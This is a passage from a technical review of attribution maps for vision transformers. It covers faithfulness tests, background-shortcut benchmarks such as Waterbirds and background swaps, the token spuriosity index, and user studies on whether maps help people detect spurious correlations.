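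Rollout scored worse than raw attention weights on every model in the table. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* found the opposite on ViT-Tiny, a much smaller vision transformer. In its deletion test, where lower is better, rollout scored 0.21 and last-layer attention 0.37. A random order scored 0.48, and Grad-CAM did no better than random. On MVTec, another set of inspection images, rollout again beat last-layer attention, but both did worse than RISE, which needs no access to the model's internals. RISE covers random parts of the image many times and averages the results.

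Mehri and colleagues also measured how far the sum of each map's scores is from the logit. Input × gradient came closer than AttnLRP, with an average error of 8.3 against 13.6, but did much worse on deletion, scoring 30.7 against 44.9. This fits the earlier point that conserving the total does not make a map faithful.

### Checking the sign

A patch can matter to a prediction by counting against it. In the picture the model mistook for a golf ball, the grass may well have lowered the logit for "lemon". A map for "lemon" that gave the grass a high positive score would correctly mark it as important but wrongly show it as evidence for "lemon".

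Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check the direction for the feature with the largest score in absolute value, $x^*$. They remove it and record the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction,

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}.$$

Removing a token with a positive score should lower the confidence, so $\Delta C$ should be positive too. A violation occurs when the score and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. To limit the missingness problem, Liu and colleagues average over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, zeroing all attention to it, and replacing it with a blank.

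They tested text classifiers on the Yelp and AgNews datasets, and models that answer questions about photographs on the VQA 2.0 dataset. The table gives the share of examples with a violation for raw attention and for three ways of combining it with its gradient.

| Score | Yelp | AgNews | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
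| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

Raw attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counts against a prediction. Multiplying them by the gradient removes most of the violations, and both the sign and the size of the gradient contribute. This supports the gradient weighting in GAE, which also had comparatively few violations on the transformers in the study. But violations were more common in models with more layers, and Liu and colleagues did not test pure image classifiers such as ViT-B. The test also checks only one feature per example, so GAE can pass it while leaving out every patch that counts against the class.

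Deletion and similar tests did not detect these errors. Liu and colleagues compared groups of examples that had many violations with groups that had few, and they scored almost the same on four standard faithfulness measures.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map for the same image each time. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot depend on that learning. In their convolutional networks, plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but Guided Backpropagation, a method popular for its crisp maps, hardly changed when they randomised the upper layers. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

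The formulas for last-layer attention and rollout do not include the final linear layer, so randomising that layer scrambles the predictions but leaves both maps unchanged. GAE and the LRP methods start from a logit, so their maps can change when the layer is randomised. Nishankar and colleagues report that HiLRP's maps depend on the learned weights.

This test can rule a method out, but passing it doesn't show that the method is faithful. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass even though its maps were noise, because the maps would change whenever the weights did.

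### Why position is a weak guide

Even a method that tracks the tokens correctly may mislead a person about the image, because a token's contents correspond less closely to its own patch in deeper layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces this change with sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a token's vector into features that people can often name. In the first layer, one feature detects L-shaped corners, but only if the corner lines up with the patch grid. Deeper features draw on more of the image, and one of them marks the foreheads of many different animals. Position features respond to particular rows, columns or patches in early layers but become diffuse in later ones, where many tokens hold similar features.

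Some background tokens even store information about the whole image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. In a large model, about 2% of the patch tokens had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These tokens tended to come from patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background.

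Darcet and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on single tokens to find out what the tokens contained. The classifiers could recover the position of an ordinary token 42% of the time, but that of a long token only 23%. Long tokens contained more information about the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft photographs, a classifier could name the type of aircraft from one long token in about 79% of cases, compared with 17% for an ordinary token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses patches with little information of their own to store information about the whole image.

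A high score on such a background token may therefore concern the object. The small GAE example from the previous section shows how, with the roles reversed. In layer 1, the grass token takes 0.5 from the object token, and in layer 2 the CLS token takes 0.4 from the grass token. The CLS row becomes

$$(1,\ 0,\ 0) + 0.4 \times (0,\ 0.5,\ 1) = (1,\ 0.2,\ 0.4),$$

in the order CLS, object, grass. Grass scores twice as high as the object, even if everything the CLS token used from it had come from the object. Last-layer attention would do worse and give the object nothing. An LRP map that continues down to the pixels should be less exposed to this error, because it follows the contents of the tokens back to where they entered.

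To fix this, Darcet and colleagues add registers, which are extra learned tokens that belong to no patch. The model can store information in them and discards them at the end. With four registers, the long patch tokens disappeared and the attention maps became smoother, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. A bright background patch is then less likely to be one the model uses for storage. However, patch tokens still exchange information as usual, and registers have no position in the image, so a map must either trace their relevance back to the patches or leave it out.

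A deletion test can expose some of these errors. Suppose a relevance map gives a patch of sky a high score because its token stores information about a bird. Removing the patch before the first layer should hardly change the prediction, because the model can probably store that information elsewhere. The map would then do worse on the test, as it should if people read it as showing which image regions matter.

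### Sufficient input subsets

A different approach is to search for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the model's confidence in a class above a threshold, usually 90%. This set is called a sufficient input subset. The search blanks out the pixels that matter least to the class and stops just before the confidence would fall below the threshold.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, found such subsets for convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. The networks still classified images confidently with 95% of each image masked, although people could no longer recognise anything in them. They call this overinterpretation, meaning that a model classifies an image confidently from pixels that look meaningless. If they are right, a map that highlights the whole object may make the model look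 more sensible than it is.

Chefer and colleagues reply in the appendix to *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*. They took four ImageNet photographs and five labels at random, among them "gibbon" and "shovel", and searched each photograph for a subset of pixels that would make a vision transformer predict each label. All 20 searches succeeded with more than 90% confidence. For example, the model classified a subset of pixels from a photograph of a rabbit as a shovel with 92% confidence. For two of the photographs, every wrong label's subset produced higher confidence than the correct class's subset.

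The model had not classified the rabbit as a shovel, so those pixels cannot explain its original decision. Chefer and colleagues compare the search to an adversarial attack. The missingness problem also supports this interpretation, since a few scattered pixels on a blank background are very different from anything in the training data.

This reply does not address further evidence from Carter and colleagues. New networks trained only on the small pixel subsets reached high accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, which suggests that the pixels carry real information about the class. But a trained network chose the pixels, and its choice could itself reveal the label. Their result shows that unrecognisable pixels can be enough for a classifier, but not that a classifier ignores the object when it sees the whole image.

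### From faithfulness to shortcuts

A relevance method can score well on average and still miss every shortcut. Suppose a classifier relies on the object in 95 of 100 photographs and on the grass in the other five. A method that always highlighted the object would do well on the 95, and its five failures would hardly lower the average. Highlighting the object is easy in ordinary test images, because it is usually large and central. In Ayyar and colleagues' deletion test on ImageNet, a map with the same bright spot in the middle of every image, whatever the image or model, scored 1.26, compared with 0.02 for a random map. AttnLRP scored 8.69, so it did much more than highlight the middle, but we cannot tell from an average whether it was also right on the few images where the background decided the answer.

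Deletion tests also work poorly when evidence is redundant, as in the earlier example where either the ball or the grass is enough for the model to predict "golf ball". If the two regions are the same size, a map that ranks the ball first gets the same score as one that ranks the grass first. Shapley values would handle this case better. They average a region's effect over many orders of removal, so they would give the ball and the grass half the credit each. Nishankar and colleagues used Shapley values as a reference for 50 images. On a Swin model, the rank correlation with the reference was about 0.5 for both HiLRP and Grad-CAM, and 0.2 for plain gradients. But calculating Shapley values also requires masking parts of the image, so they have the same missingness problem.

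Some benchmarks also test localisation, meaning how much of the map falls on the object. Mehri and colleagues, for example, treat object outlines as an objective reference for the truly relevant regions. Localisation measures plausibility. If a model uses background grass, a faithful map loses points for showing it, so choosing a method by this score favours maps that hide shortcuts. In the HiLRP paper, a blurred spot at the centre of the image beat every attribution method on two common localisation measures.

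Even where the test is sound, it cannot distinguish between features in the same part of an image, such as the colour and texture of an elephant's skin. No faithfulness score can show that a feature is a shortcut either, because that depends on whether the feature is still associated with the label in other images. To find out whether maps reveal shortcuts, researchers must first establish, without using a map, that a model relies on one.

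## How much do vision transformers rely on shortcuts when this is tested directly?

Researchers can measure how much a model relies on a shortcut without using a relevance map. They can swap the background or delete parts of the image and check whether the model's answer changes, or compare its accuracy on images with and without the shortcut.

### Swapping the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as "dog", "insect" and "fish". They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. In one test set, the new background came from a photograph of the same class, and in another from a photograph of a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two sets.

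A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 82.3% of the same-class images correctly and 76.3% of the random ones, a gap of 6.0 points. The same architecture trained only on the nine classes had a gap of 14.3 points, and Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference.

The same-class set is an important control. The ImageNet-trained network classified 96.2% of the original photographs correctly, and cutting and pasting lowered its accuracy by about 14 points even when the new background suited the object. Without this control, the whole 20-point loss would have seemed to come from reliance on the background.

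An average gap also doesn't show the worst cases. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. They also estimated that the network needs the background to classify about 35% of images, which it classified correctly in their original form but not when the object was on a random background. This figure is probably too high, since some of those failures may come from a misleading new background or a badly cut-out object.

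Early results on this test were mixed and depended on which convolutional network the transformers were compared with. *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared BiT, a family of convolutional networks, with DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone with heavily altered copies of the images. The transformers had smaller background gaps, and the gap shrank as the transformers got larger. Training BiT on the same altered images made it more accurate on swapped backgrounds but widened its gap, so the alterations do not explain the transformers' advantage. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021), a vision transformer did better than BiT but worse than an ordinary ResNet-50.

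### Groups with and without the shortcut

Waterbirds is a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto water or land backgrounds. Most of the waterbirds in its 4,795 training images are on water, and only 56 are on land. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned transformers and BiT networks on this dataset. They also pasted 11,788 birds onto both backgrounds and measured consistency, the share of correctly classified birds whose predicted class stayed the same when the background changed. Some models had been pretrained on ImageNet and others on ImageNet-21k, which is about ten times larger. All figures are percentages.

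| Model | Pretraining data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 96.8 | 89.3 | 93.9 |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | ImageNet-21k | 94.9 | 80.5 | 92.9 |
| DeiT-B | ImageNet | 85.9 | 44.6 | 71.9 |
| BiT-S-R50x3 | ImageNet | 87.0 | 60.3 | 77.8 |

The transformer's worst-group accuracy was 9 points higher than the convolutional network's with the larger pretraining set and 16 points lower with the smaller one. Pretraining made more difference than architecture. However, the amount of data may not explain the whole 45-point gap between ViT-B and DeiT-B, because they also differ in how heavily their training images were altered.

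Transformers seem to have an advantage because they learn more from a few counterexamples. When Ghosal and colleagues removed 90% of the waterbirds on land from the training set, a small BiT network's performance fell almost to chance, while a small transformer's fell less sharply. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a harsher test with no counterexamples. During training, each of two similar animals appears in only one setting, such as snow or grass, and most of the test images swap the settings. A model that fails this test has learned a rule that is consistent with all its training data.

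Ghosal and colleagues attribute the transformers' robustness to attention, partly because attention rollout highlighted beaks, claws and feathers. But rollout gives the same map whichever class is being explained, and whether such maps show what a model relies on is the question here. The researchers also found that worst-group accuracy fell when they stopped patches from attending to distant ones. However, they had trained the model without this restriction, so accuracy may have fallen only because the restriction damaged the model.

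### Noise and natural photographs

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added noise to either the object or the background and defined relative foreground sensitivity as

$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})},$$

where $a_{bg}$ is accuracy with noise on the background, $a_{fg}$ accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar{a}$ their mean. The denominator is the largest difference possible at that mean. If accuracy is 90% with a noisy background and 70% with a noisy object, the score is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. A negative score means that noise on the background does more harm.

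Transformers sometimes scored below ResNets when the noise was weak, but their scores rose as it got stronger. DeiT scored well below ViT, which matches their order on Waterbirds. CLIP, which learns by matching images to captions, also tended to score lower than models trained on class labels.

Moayeri and colleagues then measured how well Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the objects' outlines. The overlap was similar across models, so it did not reveal their large differences in sensitivity.

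In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) used unedited photographs. They found spurious cues for 357 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and sorted the photographs in each of those classes by how strongly the cues were present. For otters, photographs taken in water came at one end and those taken on land at the other. All 89 models they tested were less accurate, on average, on photographs with weak cues. The same classes tended to have large accuracy gaps in every model, so the researchers concluded that the training data matter far more than the training method.

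The two studies disagree about networks trained to resist adversarial attacks. They were the least biased models on the sorted photographs, but among the ResNets in the noise test they were the most sensitive to backgrounds relative to objects. A model can react strongly to noise on water but weakly to the absence of water. Natural photographs also have confounds, since an otter on land may be in a pose that is harder to recognise.

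### Vision-language models

Models that combine images with text show similar weaknesses, even though they train on far more varied data. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP, without fine-tuning on the biased dataset, correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds against water backgrounds but only 70.1% against land.

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) used an image-editing model to place each of 1,650 ImageNet photographs, from 33 classes, in 20 different settings. The accuracy of a CLIP ViT-B fell by an average of 23.8 points, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. The average includes any accuracy lost because of the editing itself, which a control like the same-class backgrounds of Xiao and colleagues would have separated out.

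To find out why CLIP failed, Agarwal and colleagues grouped similar patches into clusters and blocked attention to one cluster at a time. They made a heat map of how much this reduced the image's match with the predicted label. They called an error background-driven if the map overlapped mainly with the background. For the ViT-B, 15.6% of the errors on the new backgrounds were background-driven, or about 7% of all images. Confusion between similar classes, such as two species of ape, was far more common. When they shrank the object, the share of errors that were background-driven roughly doubled.

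This casts doubt on CounterAnimal, a popular test that compares photographs of animals in common and uncommon settings. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the images in common settings and 46.6% in uncommon ones, but the share of those errors driven by the background was almost the same, at 6.2% and 7.3%. That finding depends on a map, but *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) supports it with an intervention. In two large CLIP models, replacing the background with plain grey hardly changed the gaps between the settings, which were around 10 and 6 points. For those models, the animals in uncommon settings must be harder to recognise for some reason other than the background.

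Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. Most of their comparisons support this, but OpenAI's original CLIP models are an exception. On the new backgrounds, 14.0% of their errors were background-driven with 32-pixel patches and 15.6% with 16-pixel patches.

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked chat models that accept images whether a given object was in the picture. For example, Llama-3.2 recognised a fire hydrant 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, averaged over the objects.

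| Model | Object and cue | Object only | Cue only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3 | 80.1 | 13.5 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 95.6 | 79.6 | 21.8 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |

Hosseini and colleagues tried up to 32 candidate cues per object and kept the one with the largest gap, so these gaps are for the strongest cue found rather than a typical one. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The newest is a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 from February 2026, so we can infer little from these results about the strongest current systems.

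Part of the problem lies in how these models process images. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder, the part that turns the image into tokens. The classifiers had a gap of about 6 points, similar to that of the full Qwen2-VL on the same dataset. Telling the models which cues to ignore did not close the gap.

How often a model reports absent objects depends heavily on the test images. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), LLaVA-1.6 did so in 56% to 65% of images, compared with 21.8% in the table. The 2026 paper's images were built to show the object's usual surroundings without the object, whereas Hosseini and colleagues searched existing photographs for a single cue.

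### The token spuriosity index

All these tests compare accuracy over many images. Kang and colleagues instead score reliance in a single image. They delete each patch token in turn, which largely avoids missingness bias, and record its influence $\Delta_k$, the fall in confidence in the correct class. They then compare the tokens inside the object's bounding box, a rectangle drawn around it, with those outside:

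$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{mean influence outside}}{\text{mean influence inside}}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{largest influence outside}}{\text{largest influence inside}}.$$

Kang and colleagues take a token spuriosity index (TSI) above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation. Suppose tokens have a mean influence of 0.004 inside the box around the object and 0.002 outside it. A-TSI, the outside mean divided by the inside mean, is then 0.5, which suggests that the model uses the object. If the largest influence in the same image is 0.03 inside the box and 0.06 on a watermark outside it, M-TSI is 2, which points to a spurious correlation with the watermark.

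Even when the A-TSI is below 1, the tokens outside the box can contribute more in total than the object. In this example, the influences outside the box add up to 0.312 and those inside to 0.16, because there are many more tokens outside.

Kang and colleagues applied the index to three versions of ViT-B on the ImageNet validation set, leaving out 11,221 images in which the box filled most of the picture. One version was trained on class labels. The other two, DINO and MAE, were first trained without labels, DINO by matching the output of a teacher network and MAE by reconstructing hidden parts of images. The table gives the mean scores for images that all three versions classified correctly and for images that at least one misclassified.

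| | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-TSI, all correct | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| M-TSI, at least one wrong | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| A-TSI, all correct | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| A-TSI, at least one wrong | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

DINO had the lowest scores throughout, and Kang and colleagues conclude that the training method substantially affects how much a model relies on spurious features. This conclusion and the seemingly contradictory one from Wang and colleagues can both be right, because the training method may change overall reliance while the data determine which classes are affected. Kang and colleagues also found many of the same classes near the top for all three models.

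They report that correctly classified images generally have lower scores. That is true of the M-TSI averages, but the supervised model and MAE had a higher A-TSI on correctly classified images. The index is also poorly suited to explaining mistakes, because it measures support for the correct class. For the lemon that a model called a golf ball, it would show which patches supported "lemon", not which ones supported "golf ball".

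Among correctly classified images, the classes "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the highest M-TSI scores in all three models, with class averages between 2.6 and 5.0. Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred high-scoring images and found watermarks, people next to sports equipment, inconsistent boxes and objects as small as a single patch. Some high scores have little to do with shortcuts. For example, pictures labelled "space bar" can look nearly identical to those labelled "typewriter keyboard", so the neighbouring keys are part of what the photograph shows.

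M-TSI also tends to be high for small objects because their boxes cover few patches. If the box covers 20 of the 196 patches and influence is unrelated to location, the most influential token will lie outside the box about 90% of the time. Kang and colleagues take the higher scores as a sign that M-TSI is better at detecting shortcuts involving small objects, but some of the increase would appear even without a shortcut.

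In a medical case study, they fine-tuned the three models to classify breast masses in mammograms and used the breast area in place of the box. In some images, the models gave weight to regions outside the breast, such as fat tissue on the chest. These examples were selected, so they do not show how common the problem is. A model that used the wrong tissue inside the breast would also get a low score.

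### How far the index can be trusted

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the index against known shortcuts. They compared it with a version that uses noise instead of deletion, on 4,375 images from 20 classes. The two versions agreed on whether the score was above 1 in 60% to 80% of cases, depending on the model. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, since two unrelated tests that each flagged 20% of images would agree 68% of the time.

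Kang and colleagues also calculated the index from maps instead of deletions. For the supervised model, the correlation with the deletion-based scores was between 0.17 and 0.31 for attention maps and between −0.01 and 0.21 for Grad-CAM. For DINO, the correlation for attention maps was much higher, between 0.59 and 0.83. So whether an attention map can replace deletion depends on how the model was trained. They did not test GAE or AttnLRP.

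A bounding box also contains background. Grass between a cow's legs counts as part of the cow, so a model that relies on the grass scores better than it should. Kang and colleagues replaced the boxes with outlines on 12,419 images, and most scores changed by less than 0.05. The changes were larger for thin or diagonal objects, which fill little of their box.

Redundancy is a more serious problem. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 if at least one of two background patches is present, and 0.1 if neither is. Deleting either patch alone changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, even though deleting both would lower the confidence by 0.8.

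Real models do seem to have much redundancy. In the supervised model, masking the most influential token lowered confidence by an average of 0.06, and masking the top 20 lowered it by only 0.20. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) describes a similar pattern, in which a network combines evidence from many patches and losing some may not change its answer. The token spuriosity index is therefore better at finding a small, isolated shortcut, such as a watermark, than a large one, such as grass that covers half the picture.

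Changing many patches together helps with this. The clusters that Agarwal and colleagues block could contain all the grass in an image, and a background swap replaces everything around the object. But neither method reveals a shortcut if the model can also recognise the class from the object alone, as in the earlier example of the ball and the grass, so researchers also have to show the model the background by itself. When Xiao and colleagues did this, the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet named the right class 17.8% of the time, and the one trained on only nine classes 43.6% of the time, against 11% for guessing.

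## Can a person find a shortcut by looking at attribution maps?

A background swap can only measure reliance on the background. An attribution map might reveal a shortcut nobody suspected, because the researcher doesn't have to decide beforehand what to change. But a person still has to notice the highlighted region, work out which feature in it the model relies on, and recognise that feature as a shortcut.

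### Wolves in the snow

Much of the popularity of this practice goes back to a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately made it bad by picking 20 training photographs in which every wolf and no husky stood in snow. They trained a simple linear classifier on features from an early layer of a convolutional network. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

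They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. The classifier had misclassified a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky, and the other eight predictions were correct. The students first saw the photographs alone, then with maps from LIME, a method that hides random combinations of image regions and fits a linear model to the effect on the prediction. After they saw the maps, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

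Twelve students had therefore guessed the shortcut without a map. The others may have found it partly because they were looking at the same photographs a second time, and no group looked at the photographs twice without maps.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the wolf test with 242 participants, split into groups that each saw only one kind of explanation. One group saw no maps, and another saw maps that highlighted visually striking regions, regardless of the model. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the model's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new photographs without maps.

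By the last round, participants without maps predicted 62.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 61.4% for those given the irrelevant maps and 84.1% for those given Grad-CAM maps. SmoothGrad and occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in output, also helped significantly. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and input × gradient did not.

This is good evidence that maps can help people find a shortcut that nobody has pointed out to them, but the conditions were favourable. The classifier had misclassified half of the photographs, so participants often saw an animal against a mismatched background. An accurate model misclassifies few images in an ordinary test set.

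Colin and colleagues used the same design to test whether people could predict how a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet would classify kit foxes and red foxes, which it often got wrong. No method helped. Their explanation is that, as described earlier, a map shows where a feature is but not what it is. Across their experiments, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

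They also compared each method's usefulness with its score on a deletion test and found no clear relationship, or possibly a slightly negative one. With only six methods and three tasks, this is weak evidence of a conflict between faithfulness and usefulness, but it does mean a good deletion score doesn't guarantee that a map will help a person.

### Seeing the background and rejecting the model

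A person may also see that a map highlights the wrong region and still accept the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network on birds pasted onto sky and dogs pasted onto a bamboo forest. The network had learned the backgrounds, since it classified 97% of pictures of sky or bamboo without an animal as the animal it had seen on that background.

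They compared the maps of 15 methods with an ideal map, bright on the background and dark on the animal. They used structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how alike two pictures look, from about 0 for unrelated pictures to 1 for identical ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. A second comparison weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the background without the animal. Every method then scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad, one of the two that had scored below 0.08, scored highest at 0.98. These high scores are less impressive than they look, because they partly measure how similar a method's own maps are to each other.

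They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and maps, and said whether they would recommend the model for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a sound model, the median rating was 4 with plain gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model that relied on backgrounds, the medians were 2, 2 and 3.

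Most testers noticed that the background model's maps missed the part of the image they had expected, but some still recommended the model. They rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method that can reveal a shortcut may not lead to reliable decisions. The fall from 4 to 2 is still large, but all the testers saw maps, so we cannot tell from the ratings how much of the fall was due to the maps.

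### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In both the wolf and the sky experiments, the shortcut was a conspicuous background. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) varied how visible the shortcut was and whether people knew about it. They used hand X-rays, which a model sorts into five age groups, knee X-rays, which it sorts into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a small hospital tag, a vertical stripe or a blurred background to the images of a single class in each dataset. Among the hand X-rays, for example, only those of children before puberty had the tag.

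They checked each model's reliance directly, without a map, by adding the signal to clean images:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x') = c \;\big|\; f(x) \neq c\big).$$

Here $x$ is a clean image, $x'$ is the same image with the signal added, and $c$ is the class the signal goes with. Suppose a model predicts classes other than "before puberty" for 100 hand X-rays without the tag. If adding the tag changes 90 of those predictions to "before puberty", the model's score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals.

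The tests covered plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop, and used structural similarity (SSIM) for four comparisons. The correct map marks only the planted signal.

| Measure | First map | Compared with | A good method scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model, image with signal | True answer | High |
| Cause for concern | Spurious model, clean image | Normal model, clean image | Low |
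| False alarm | Normal model, image with signal | Spurious model, image with signal | Low |
| False alarm against the true answer | Normal model, image with signal | True answer | Low |

The next table shows how closely the maps matched the true answer when the signal was the tag.

| Data and model | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, spurious | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
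| Hands, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees, spurious | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, spurious | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the hand X-rays, the maps of spurious models matched the true answer at 0.65 to 0.81, and those of normal models at 0.46 to 0.61, although the normal models ignored the tag. On the dog photographs, the difference almost disappeared. With plain gradients, the maps of normal models were closer to the true answer than those of spurious models. Seeing the tag highlighted on a dog photograph would therefore tell a person almost nothing about whether the model relied on it.

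Guided Backprop marked the tag best in spurious models, but it also had the highest scores for normal models in every task. This fits the earlier test, which it failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised.

All four methods did badly on the blurred background. The maps of spurious models matched the true answer at only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks. The size of the failure is uncertain, because an appendix table for the hand X-rays gives much higher figures for blur, from 0.49 to 0.92, under a differently named measure that seems to make the same comparison. Some failure is still to be expected, because even a map that marked the background perfectly would not show a person that the model was using the background's blur rather than its content.

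Adebayo and colleagues conclude that maps can confirm a visible shortcut that a person already suspects. This requires making maps of images that contain the suspected feature, for the class associated with it. *ViG-Bias* (2024) offers some support for this use. It reports that, in an experiment on recognising blond hair, a biased model's Grad-CAM maps overlapped significantly more with the face, the known shortcut, on images that went against the bias. But this comparison required an outline of the face, so someone had to decide to check the face.

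The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the check in this form. Students add a white square to every training picture of a car, train a model to tell cars from cats, and look for the square in the model's Grad-CAM maps. The book warns that such tools can distinguish a real signal from a shortcut "only if you know to check".

### Images without the shortcut

The cause-for-concern measure is meant for the harder case, where a person doesn't know the shortcut and looks only at clean images. If the maps of spurious and normal models look alike on those images, the person has no reason to suspect a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail in this case.

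Their figures for the tag do not support this conclusion for three of the four methods. The similarity between the maps of spurious and normal models was 0.32 to 0.42 for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, so the maps differed considerably. Only Guided Backprop, at 0.64 to 0.75, produced fairly similar maps.

The conclusion may still be right for a different reason. A hospital that buys a classifier has one model and no normal version to compare it with. Staff who saw a somewhat unusual map of a hand would not know what the map should look like. Even with two models, they could not tell from a difference between the maps which model was spurious. Two normal models that started from different random weights would also produce different maps, and the measure doesn't show how large that difference would be.

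An error caused by a missing shortcut is especially hard to diagnose from an attribution map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a ResNet-18 that learned to recognise sheep by a patch planted in the training images. When shown a sheep without the patch, it often predicted "cow". A Grad-CAM map of that image cannot highlight the missing patch. The paper instead finds the patch by tracing the prediction back to the training images that influenced it most and mapping those images.

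Someone who looks at maps one at a time may therefore have to come across the right image before noticing a shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) observes that most analyses of maps still work this way and proposes comparing whole datasets instead. The next section examines this approach.

### Telling people what to look for

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious signals and gave the other no hint. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier.

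One group of participants saw SmoothGrad maps, and a second saw no explanation. A third saw concept activation, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user defines with example images, such as pictures with a hospital tag. A fourth saw the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no hint | Normal model, hint | Spurious model, no hint | Spurious model, hint |
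|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

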